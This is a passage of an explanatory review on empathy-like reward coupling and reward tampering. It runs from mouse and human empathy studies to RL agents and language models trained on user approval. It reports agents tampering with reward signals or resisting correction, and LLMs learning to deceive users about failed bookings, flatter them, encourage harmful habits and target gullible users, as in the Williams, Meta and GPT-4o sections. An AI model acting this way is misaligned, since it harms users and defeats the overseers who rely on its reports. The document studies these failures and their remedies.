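Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, raised this problem about a similar study by Sun and colleagues, in which unconscious and dead mice lay on their backs while supposedly sleeping mice lay on their bellies. Mice groomed the unconscious and dead animals and pulled at their mouths, but did little to the sleeping ones. Arakawa suggests that the unusual posture and open mouth prompted ordinary grooming, which led the mice to pull out the tongue or remove debris. The video analysis also counted contact with the face as grooming,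 because it could not detect licking.

Cao's mice, unlike Sun's, did not pull the tongues of dead animals. This makes it less likely that an open mouth alone triggers tongue pulling, but the mice could have been responding to warmth, smell or breathing. A better test of intention would make tongue pulling useless and offer the mouse a different way to wake its cagemate.

### Choosing whether to empathise

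People can also avoid another's feelings by not trying to share them. In 2019, Daryl Cameron and colleagues introduced the empathy selection task to measure how often people do this. In each round, a participant chooses between two decks of cards, then sees a photograph of a person. Depending on the deck, the participant is asked either to share the person's feelings or to describe the person's appearance objectively. In Cameron's studies, most people preferred to describe the person's appearance.

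Moche, Noryd and colleagues gave the task to 296 Americans in *To empathize with a group or an individual* (2025). Each participant made 20 choices about photographs of individuals and 20 about photographs of groups, and wrote three keywords after each choice. They chose to empathise in 34% of rounds with individuals and 53% of rounds with groups, the latter only just significantly above half (p = 0.047).

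Participants rated empathising as more distressing than describing, by about 0.5 points on a 7-point scale for individuals and 0.4 for groups, so distress does not explain why they empathised more often with groups. The gap in effort differed more. On a 5-point scale, empathising took 0.8 points more effort than describing for individuals, but only 0.2 more for groups. Describing a group was harder than describing one person, so participants saved less effort by avoiding empathy. They also felt more successful at empathising with groups than with individuals.

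The photographs may have contributed to this result. The group photographs showed whole bodies and a wider range of expressions, which gave participants more clues about people's feelings than the individual photographs, which showed only a face, usually with a neutral expression.

People in Cameron's research avoided empathising with happy faces as well as sad ones, so they were not only protecting themselves from unpleasant emotions. But nobody in Moche's photographs was in obvious need, and participants had no opportunity to help. The task measures whether people will make the effort to share a feeling, which they may not need to do to help someone.

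An artificial agent could face a similar choice if it had to spend time or energy finding out how its partner was doing. It might then neglect its partner without ever perceiving distress.

### When leaving costs less than helping

The difference between distress and concern affects what a designer can achieve by increasing the coupling weight. Suppose an agent loses d points if it watches its partner suffer, c points if it helps and e points if it leaves, and loses nothing for suffering it cannot see. It will choose the option that loses it the fewest points. With c = 3 and e = 1, it leaves whether d is 5 or 50. A larger coupling weight raises d, which makes watching worse but gives the agent no reason to prefer helping to leaving.

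Now suppose the agent also loses 4 points if its partner continues to suffer out of sight. It then loses 1 + 4 = 5 points by leaving, so helping is the better choice. When leaving was easy, Batson's low-empathy students mostly left, like the first agent, while the high-empathy students mostly helped, like the second.

In a simulation, a designer can keep subtracting points for a partner's distress while the agent looks away. But if the penalty depends on the agent's own estimate of its partner's condition from what it sees, looking away can end the penalty unless the agent remembers that the partner was in trouble. Yoshida and Man's Possessor inferred its Partner's hunger from an expression that was always on display. A version of Batson's experiment for this agent would let it cover the display with less effort than carrying food to the Partner.

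## When the agent can change the other's reward signal

An agent that could cover its partner's display might also be able to change what the display shows. This possibility led to a long argument about an early proposal for safe AI. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into far more capable ones, which would gain reward when people were happy and lose it when people were unhappy.

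Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, also wanted the machines to have no interests of their own, so their reward would depend entirely on how people seemed to be doing. Hibbard did foresee that a machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, and wanted the reward to resemble a mother's love instead, which values each child.

### The argument over manufactured smiles

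Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that such a machine could earn reward without improving anyone's life. According to a message reproduced in Hibbard's email *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Yudkowsky thought that either a euphoria drug or quintillions of microscopic mannequins would satisfy the reward. In a later version of the objection, the machine covers the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

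Hibbard replied in 2003 that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long run, such as family life, freedom and meaningful work. As an example, he said that he loved the happy sound of his wife's voice but did not want to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that the smiley-face story is inconsistent because it requires an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

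Yudkowsky (2006), in the email *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that the AI's intelligence was irrelevant because the recogniser determines the reward. The AI has no reason to report that the recogniser is giving results the programmers didn't want. An AI could know that a mannequin is not a happy person and still build mannequins if the recogniser scored them as smiles.

Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* explains why a recogniser trained to detect smiles might also accept molecular smiley faces. If the training photographs, labelled "smile" or "not a smile", contain no such faces, they fit both a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles and one that excludes them, so the recogniser could learn either. Even with a perfect recogniser of human smiles, the AI could still fix people's faces into permanent smiles.

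Hibbard's 2001 design is especially vulnerable to this objection, because a fixed recogniser from a simple machine would have to withstand a far more capable machine. By 2004 Hibbard had revised the design so that the recogniser would keep learning from people's agreement about who was happy. That would correct some mistakes but also give the AI a reason to influence what people agreed on.

Another critic suggested that the AI could leave people's pleasure centres switched on. Hibbard (2006), in another email titled *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that most people would not recognise this as long-term life satisfaction. This answer works only while people keep their present standards. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, conceded that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy.

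The argument covers three ways to raise a partner's signal without providing the help the designer wanted:

- **Corrupting the reading.** The mannequins make the signal rise although no person is any happier.
- **Changing the partner's state.** A drug may produce real pleasure, so the reading is accurate, but pleasure is only part of what most people want from life.
- **Changing what the partner wants.** The partner then sincerely reports being satisfied with something that is easy to provide.

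A more accurate recogniser protects only against corrupted readings.

### A third move in the prisoner's dilemma

Baker's prisoner's dilemma shows how the coupling weight affects the incentive to tamper. Suppose the coupled agent has a third move that gives it a reward of 0 of its own and sets its partner's reward signal to 10, though the partner gains nothing. The table shows the agent's coupled reward when its partner cooperates.

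| Coupling weight w | Cooperate (2 + 2w) | Defect (4 − 2w) | Tamper (10w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1/3 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Tampering beats cooperation when w is above 1/4 and beats defection when w is above 1/3. In the original game, cooperation was the best move at any weight above 1/2, but when tampering is available, cooperation is not the best move at any weight.

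Tampering scores 8w − 2 points more than cooperation, which is 2 points at w = 1/2 and 6 points at w = 1. A designer who responds to a lack of help by increasing the weight therefore makes tampering more attractive. Against a partner that defects, tampering is the best move at any positive weight.

The designer could penalize tampering, but the penalty would have to exceed 8w − 2, so a more strongly coupled agent needs a larger penalty. The designer could also cap the signal. If it cannot exceed 4, the highest payoff in the original game, tampering yields only 4w, and cooperating with a cooperator is the best move for weights between 1/2 and 1. The cap does not help when the partner defects, because tampering still yields 4w while cooperating yields 4w − 2.

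Training can reinforce tampering only after the agent tries it, so an agent that never discovers that move could still learn to cooperate.

### Tampering with a reward function or its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analysed tampering in a small grid world where an agent is meant to push diamonds into a goal area. In one version, a program rewards the agent for each diamond it sees in the goal area, but the agent can add fake diamonds to its view. It earns the most by covering its view with them and then walking to the goal area.

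The researchers' main remedy, which they credit to a later paper by Hibbard, is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. An agent that has taped pictures to its lens has enough information to work out that the diamonds are fake. This would also give a coupled agent less incentive to look away, since its reward would stay low as long as it believed its partner was suffering.

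The remedy works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's internal beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is really going. It does not prevent the agent from drugging its partner, because the agent would correctly believe that the partner felt pleasure.

In another version, the agent can change the reward function itself. The function at first wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two other squares to switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard reinforcement learner that maximises its reward makes both values positive and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

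Everitt and colleagues consider agents that judge future outcomes by their current reward function, so they gain nothing from installing a more generous one. Such an agent may still resist correction. If it anticipates that a new function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its function will stay the same, it has no reason to avoid the user or to change the reward values on its own, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

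This result depends on the reward function being "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A partner's wants are not private in this sense, because a partner persuaded by the agent to want less will make different requests and choices, which may benefit the agent. The researchers also assume that the intended task is fixed. Their remedies can protect a rule stored in a computer but don't cover an agent that changes what its partner wants.

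### Choosing whom to ask

An agent that has to learn what its partner wants can influence the answer it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor.

In their grid world, money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Money is worth 10 points if banking is the right career, and the stethoscope is worth 1 point if medicine is. Each step subtracts 0.1 points. The first parent the agent asks determines which career its reward function favours. Until then, the reward function weights both careers equally.

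The researchers compared this agent with one that uses the answer the mother would have given under a fixed policy of going straight to her. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the asking agent does | Score it expects | Its correct score | Score of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
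| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer, and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first two cases, both agents can predict the answers from experience. In the first case, the asking agent still visits the mother, although the detour loses 0.4 points whichever career is right, because only her actual answer makes the money worth the full 10 points. In the second case, it avoids asking because the answer "doctor" would leave it with only a 1-point prize. The agent resembles a person who looks away from someone in need, except that it avoids information rather than distress.

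Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it should expect to learn. Being uninfluenceable is a stricter standard than being unriggable, and requires that the reward function depend only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change.

A chess example shows why the stricter standard matters. A coin toss decides which side an agent plays, and the agent normally wants that side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to want the other side to win instead. This choice doesn't change the odds that it will want white or black to win, so the process is not riggable. But an agent that does so can reach its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

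A coupled agent that asked its partner what to do would have similar perverse incentives. It might consult whichever family member wanted the least, or delay asking until it was too late to help.

### When the partner's wants can change

Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as fixed, but people change their minds, sometimes because of the agent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a model for this. Besides the state of the world, their model includes a person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one to another. An objective for the AI then has the form

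total score = Σ R_θ(state, action, next state)

where the sum runs over all time steps. The designer has to decide which θ judges each step.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates being shown more at +100. If the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. For any period longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

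Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe influence that seems desirable, even though it may seem obvious that Bob's original preferences should count for more. For instance, Bob might hate his first piano lessons and later love to play. We cannot distinguish the two cases using the mathematics alone.

Planning over a shorter period does not reliably solve the problem either. It prevents the AI from benefiting from Bob's conversion, but it can also leave the long-term harm of influence out of the AI's planning. A recommender system optimized only for the next click will favour clickbait, even if users later lose trust in its recommendations.

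The researchers compared eight objectives using several small examples. In one, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Can reward converting Bob |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so even one step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile |
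| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the AI | Can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with no AI influence allowed | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Short-sighted | The person now, for one step only | Can reward clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
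| Privileged | The person in a cognitive state the designer considers correct | Requires a value judgement, and can still lead the person away from that state |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every cognitive state the person could reach | May allow nothing, as in Bob's case |

Under the last objective, an AI may act only if each of the person's possible selves would judge the result at least as good as doing nothing. Each of the eight objectives either risked unwelcome influence or was too cautious to be practical. The examples are simple and use no data from real people, so they prove that these failures are possible but not how common they are.

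### Keeping the partner's original wants

Scoring an agent by what its partner initially wanted removes the most direct reason to change the partner's wants. An AI would gain nothing by persuading Bob to enjoy conspiracy theories, because its score would still depend on what Bob originally wanted. It would also score badly for giving him a drug he had not wanted beforehand.

But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, this objective rewards the AI for keeping him one. If he later loses interest by chance, the best policy under this objective is to convert him again, whatever he now wants. Asking him for his preferences periodically may not help, since a person the AI has kept in one state is likely to endorse that state.

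An agent can also change someone's wants by satisfying them. Derek, for example, initially wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, so the AI encourages him to become one. He then dislikes the life and rates each further step at −10, but these ratings don't count because the AI is scored by his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues show that the gap between that score and the person's current satisfaction can become arbitrarily large.

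Two papers from 2026 accept that preferences should be able to change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* argues against freezing them and warns that agents may acquire hidden incentives to make users' preferences more predictable. *Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how preferences may change, such as bounding an AI's influence and requiring that people endorse the change on reflection. It acknowledges that designers must still judge which changes count as improvements, as Carroll and colleagues also had to.

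### Making the reward impossible to influence

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any process for learning a reward function uninfluenceable. They compare three instructions to an AI. If its reward is whatever someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot change the contents. If its reward is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own instructions. If its reward is whatever the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the AI on, it can still write in the envelope but gains nothing by doing so.

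The comparison agent in the banker-doctor world works on the same principle. It beat the asking agent's correct score in all three cases in the table, but this depended on the designers choosing the right parent. Armstrong and colleagues also note that someone must first define terms such as "asking" and "parent", and that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

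An agent that cannot influence its reward function may still have an incentive to learn about it faster, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcibly interrogate its user to do so. It could also ignore a genuine correction on the grounds that the user would not have made it in the imagined world without the agent.

When a person's wants are changing, the envelope method resembles the objective based on the person's natural preference shifts, which could still make Derek a poet. The method would also ignore good changes that happened only because of the AI, such as a student's new interest in a subject the AI had taught. And if the reward function it protects counts only pleasure, giving the person a drug still raises the reward.

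### Giving the partner more choices

An agent that aims to give its partner more options doesn't need to learn what the partner wants. It gains nothing directly by persuading the partner to want less, and it would usually score badly if it used a drug that left the partner blissful but passive.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers this way. The simplest version counts how many states the partner could be in after a given number of steps. A more practical one takes their probabilities into account:

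choice = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that the partner ends up in state s. With logarithms to base 2, a partner equally likely to reach any of four squares has 2 bits of choice. If it is 97% likely to reach one square and 1% likely to reach each of the others, it has only about 0.24 bits.

The helper did not know the partner's goal, which in the first experiments was an apple. In one grid, the helper could open a door for its partner by standing on a switch. In another, the apple lay at the end of a corridor that the helper could block. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future opened the door and kept out of the corridor. Some short-sighted helpers blocked the corridor and kept their partner from the apple, because entering the dead end would have reduced the partner's options.

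Rewarding choice worked better in more complicated games. In a foraging game where two agents had to collect apples together, a helper rewarded for how much choice its partner had did about as well as one that shared its partner's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for their partner's amount of choice protected it better than helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the choice reward gave the helpers useful feedback at every step, while the shared reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the partner.

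For these two games, the researchers measured choice as the spread of probabilities over the partner's next action. By this measure, a partner that acts at random has the most choice, and one that knows exactly what it wants has little. A helper could therefore raise its own reward through another kind of manipulation, confusing its partner. The researchers fixed the partner's policy before they trained the helpers, so the helpers could not change it, but a human partner would be easier to confuse.

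### Giving the partner more control

Empowerment measures how much the partner's actions affect what happens next. If A is the partner's sequence of actions and S is the resulting state, the mutual information between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H measures uncertainty, so I measures how much knowing the partner's actions helps predict the result. Empowerment is the highest value of I over all ways of choosing actions. A passenger in a car that steers at random could end up in many places but has no control over which, so the passenger has no empowerment. Confusing the partner doesn't raise empowerment either, because empowerment depends on what the partner could do, not on what it usually does.

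Empowerment is hard to calculate, so practical methods approximate it. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested one such method, Assistance via Empowerment, in the two grids with apples.

| Steps looked ahead | Opened the door | Kept the corridor clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |
| 12 | No | No |

No setting passed both tests. The researchers suspect the approximation mixed the helper's own empowerment with its partner's. The method also needs a simulator of the environment, which the researchers' own helpers did not need.

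Empowering one person can take control away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 5 × 5 grids with movable boxes. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment, estimated from how the user actually behaved, and others to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each percentage comes from 100 layouts.

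| What the assistant could do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained to infer user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any decrease, so an assistant whose side effects were good as often as bad would score about 50%. The 96% score is therefore the clearest evidence of harm. The assistants with that score repeatedly froze the bystander, probably because its movements interfered with their inferences about the user's goal. Assistants trained on empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random and had less reason to stop it. But they caused harm in other ways, such as pushing a box towards the bystander's goal and then standing on the goal for the rest of the episode.

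Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. Across 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. As with summed rewards, someone must decide how much weight to give each person, and the assistant needs information about what actions each bystander can take.

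*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the idea to many people, with a rule for combining their individual levels of power. Its measure of power uses an explicit model of human behavior, which can account for people's limited rationality and what they know about the AI's actions. This could prevent an assistant from being rewarded for options that people don't know about or couldn't use. However, it also makes the assistant's reward only as reliable as the model.

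### Limiting what the agent can do

Designers could instead limit the agent's ability to find manipulative strategies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed measure of outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. A measure accurate enough to prevent this would require impractically detailed information about what the designer wants. Under the same conditions, random or simple behavior is safe.

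This result counts against Hibbard's hope that a more intelligent machine would see why manufactured smiles are wrong. If the machine's reward still depends on a faulty recogniser, greater intelligence gives it more ways to exploit the faults. The paper also shows that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can both prevent catastrophe and produce valuable outcomes.

In the extended prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cannot find the third move will cooperate with a cooperator at any weight above 1/2. Its partner benefits as long as the agent cannot find that move. If a later version of the agent finds it, the same coupling will reward that version for tampering with its partner's reward signal.

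## Language models rewarded by their users' approval

A chatbot rewarded for its users' approval can tamper with its reward signal in an ordinary conversation, without having to discover a special move. It can raise approval by flattering a user, hiding a mistake or encouraging a bad decision.

Many developers fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare replies, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The raters are often paid annotators, but companies also use reactions from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up. This is reward coupling in which the agent has no reward of its own:

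u = w × user's approval

A larger w cannot make the model less selfish, because the model has no competing reward to pursue. Developers often add rewards for correctness or safety, but these represent other things the developers want, not interests of the model.

A thumbs-up is only a user's report, unlike the reward signals in most of the multi-agent games. Users often give it before they know how the advice will turn out, and the model's words influence what they expect. Some users are also more easily swayed than others.

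### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an early experiment on this problem. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model that at first behaved well in nearly all their tests. In most settings, another copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model to write more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second.

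| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Conversations in which they took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

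Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, the model told a pharmacist with a gambling addiction that taking medicine from work to sell was only borrowing. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

The settings were artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took a risk had a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it would be.

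### Different replies for different users

Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

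Such a small group is enough if the model can tell which users can be swayed. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by 2 points if the user can be swayed and lowers it by 4 points otherwise. A model that cannot tell users apart gains from harmful replies only if more than two thirds of users can be swayed, but one that can identify those users gains however few of them there are, because it can give everyone else a good reply.

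The model can use clues other than gullibility to identify users who can be swayed. In a follow-up experiment where half the users could be swayed, it learned to identify them by their favourite colour, which was red for those users and blue for the rest. When both kinds of user began with identical messages and profiles, so that the model had to tell them apart during the conversation, it gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with users who could be swayed and 20% of those with the others.

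Because of this selective behaviour, a model can easily pass the transfer test by accident. If 2% of users can be swayed, a test with 30 randomly chosen users has a 55% chance of including none of them. After training with the 2% group, the model also scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong.

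Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained this way to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but these results show a model can express concern for a user while encouraging something that harms them.

### Safeguards that only partly worked

The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. In the therapy setting, this had little effect on harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have thought the problem was solved.

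They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this subtler tactic, even though its input showed that the tool had failed and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

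### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has since trained a model on reactions from real users. Users of its chatbot could mark a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts from users.

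| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful, and reactions increased most in emotional conversations such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. The models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight learned to imitate these endings without making the conversation itself good, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason.

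*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of failure as exploiting surface features that happen to accompany high scores. The failure is less serious than encouraging an addiction, but it follows the pattern of the extended prisoner's dilemma, where a larger coupling weight makes tampering more attractive. Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing a lower weight, and they consider how to solve it completely an open question.

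The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. A model trained only on approval would lack this protection against users who want help with something harmful, so it would be vulnerable under the exploitation test.

### The GPT-4o update

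In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company released the update on April 24 and 25. By April 27, it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

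The update combined several changes, including the use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report how the model would have behaved without the new signal.

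Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not specifically identified sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user response and later called that decision wrong. The same bias could therefore have affected both the training signal and the trial meant to catch training errors.

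### Why training on approval increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a preference for agreement among raters can grow during training. In an idealised version of the usual method, training changes the probability of each reply according to

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees in 20% of its replies. If every agreeing reply earns 1 point more than every correction, agreement rises to 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2. If the model originally agreed only 1% of the time, agreement rises to just 7% at β = 2. Models that rarely agree with a false belief to begin with are thus less affected.

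Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing replies often received higher rewards, and that this difference changed behaviour in every configuration they tested. They propose penalising agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. In the example, a 1-point penalty would keep agreement at its original 20%, not eliminate it. Developers would still need a way to recognise when a reply agreed with the user.

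People tend to prefer agreement, even when it worsens their judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The study's 2025 preprint reports that they rated its replies 9% higher in quality.

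These effects persisted after the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. Williams and colleagues showed how a model could single out a few especially susceptible users, but milder sycophancy seems to influence a much broader group.

Ratings from real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, to those that could replace their moral judgement and to those that could lead them to act against their own values. The most severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

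These ratings don't prove that users preferred the harmful parts, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and the researchers could not see how the same person would have rated a better reply. But training a model directly on such ratings would do little to discourage these conversations.

### Waiting until users know the outcome

One possible remedy is to ask for approval later, when users know whether the advice was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. Customers wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see which products had it. A customer got a utility of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable one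 was $400 gave 0.8.

During training, a larger language model played the customers and simulated what happened after they made a decision. When customers rated the chatbot immediately, it learned to claim that products had features they lacked, and satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. When customers learned the simulated outcome before rating the chatbot, satisfaction and utility both rose. The simulation could be wrong, but the chatbot's claims did not affect which features a product turned out to have, so the chatbot had no incentive to exaggerate them.

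The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly identical, so a developer who saw only those would not have known which chatbot served people better. This is good evidence that delayed judgement can help when a later fact reveals the mistake. However, the researchers gave the participants their requirements, and the television either had 8K resolution or did not. Liang and colleagues note that longer chains of cause and effect may need more elaborate simulations.

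Sharma and colleagues found some conversations in which users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, in some cases by ending relationships. Most of these users still held the belief, and such conversations received more approval than average. Users who regretted sending messages written by the AI gave much less approval. Delayed ratings would therefore penalise the model for the regretted messages, but could reward it for a lasting delusion. They could also reward a model for changing what someone wants, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

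### Expert review and measures of wellbeing

Experts may notice problems that users miss, as some of OpenAI's testers did. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the outside annotator who will judge its reply, so it cannot tailor its manipulation to that person. But it can still learn tactics that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions.

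Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They sampled up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over a user's judgement, then selected the reply that the reward model scored highest. This did not substantially change the share of replies that did so. The reward model thus appeared better than raw user approval, but it did not reliably give the less harmful replies higher scores.

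After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. This gives expert judgement more influence over releases without making it a reward the model can learn to exploit. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

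That would require a measure of long-term satisfaction that sycophancy does not also raise. Return visits to a chatbot are easy to record, and Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because users who gave more were more likely to remain active. But Cheng's participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot, so rewarding a model for repeat use could make sycophancy worse.

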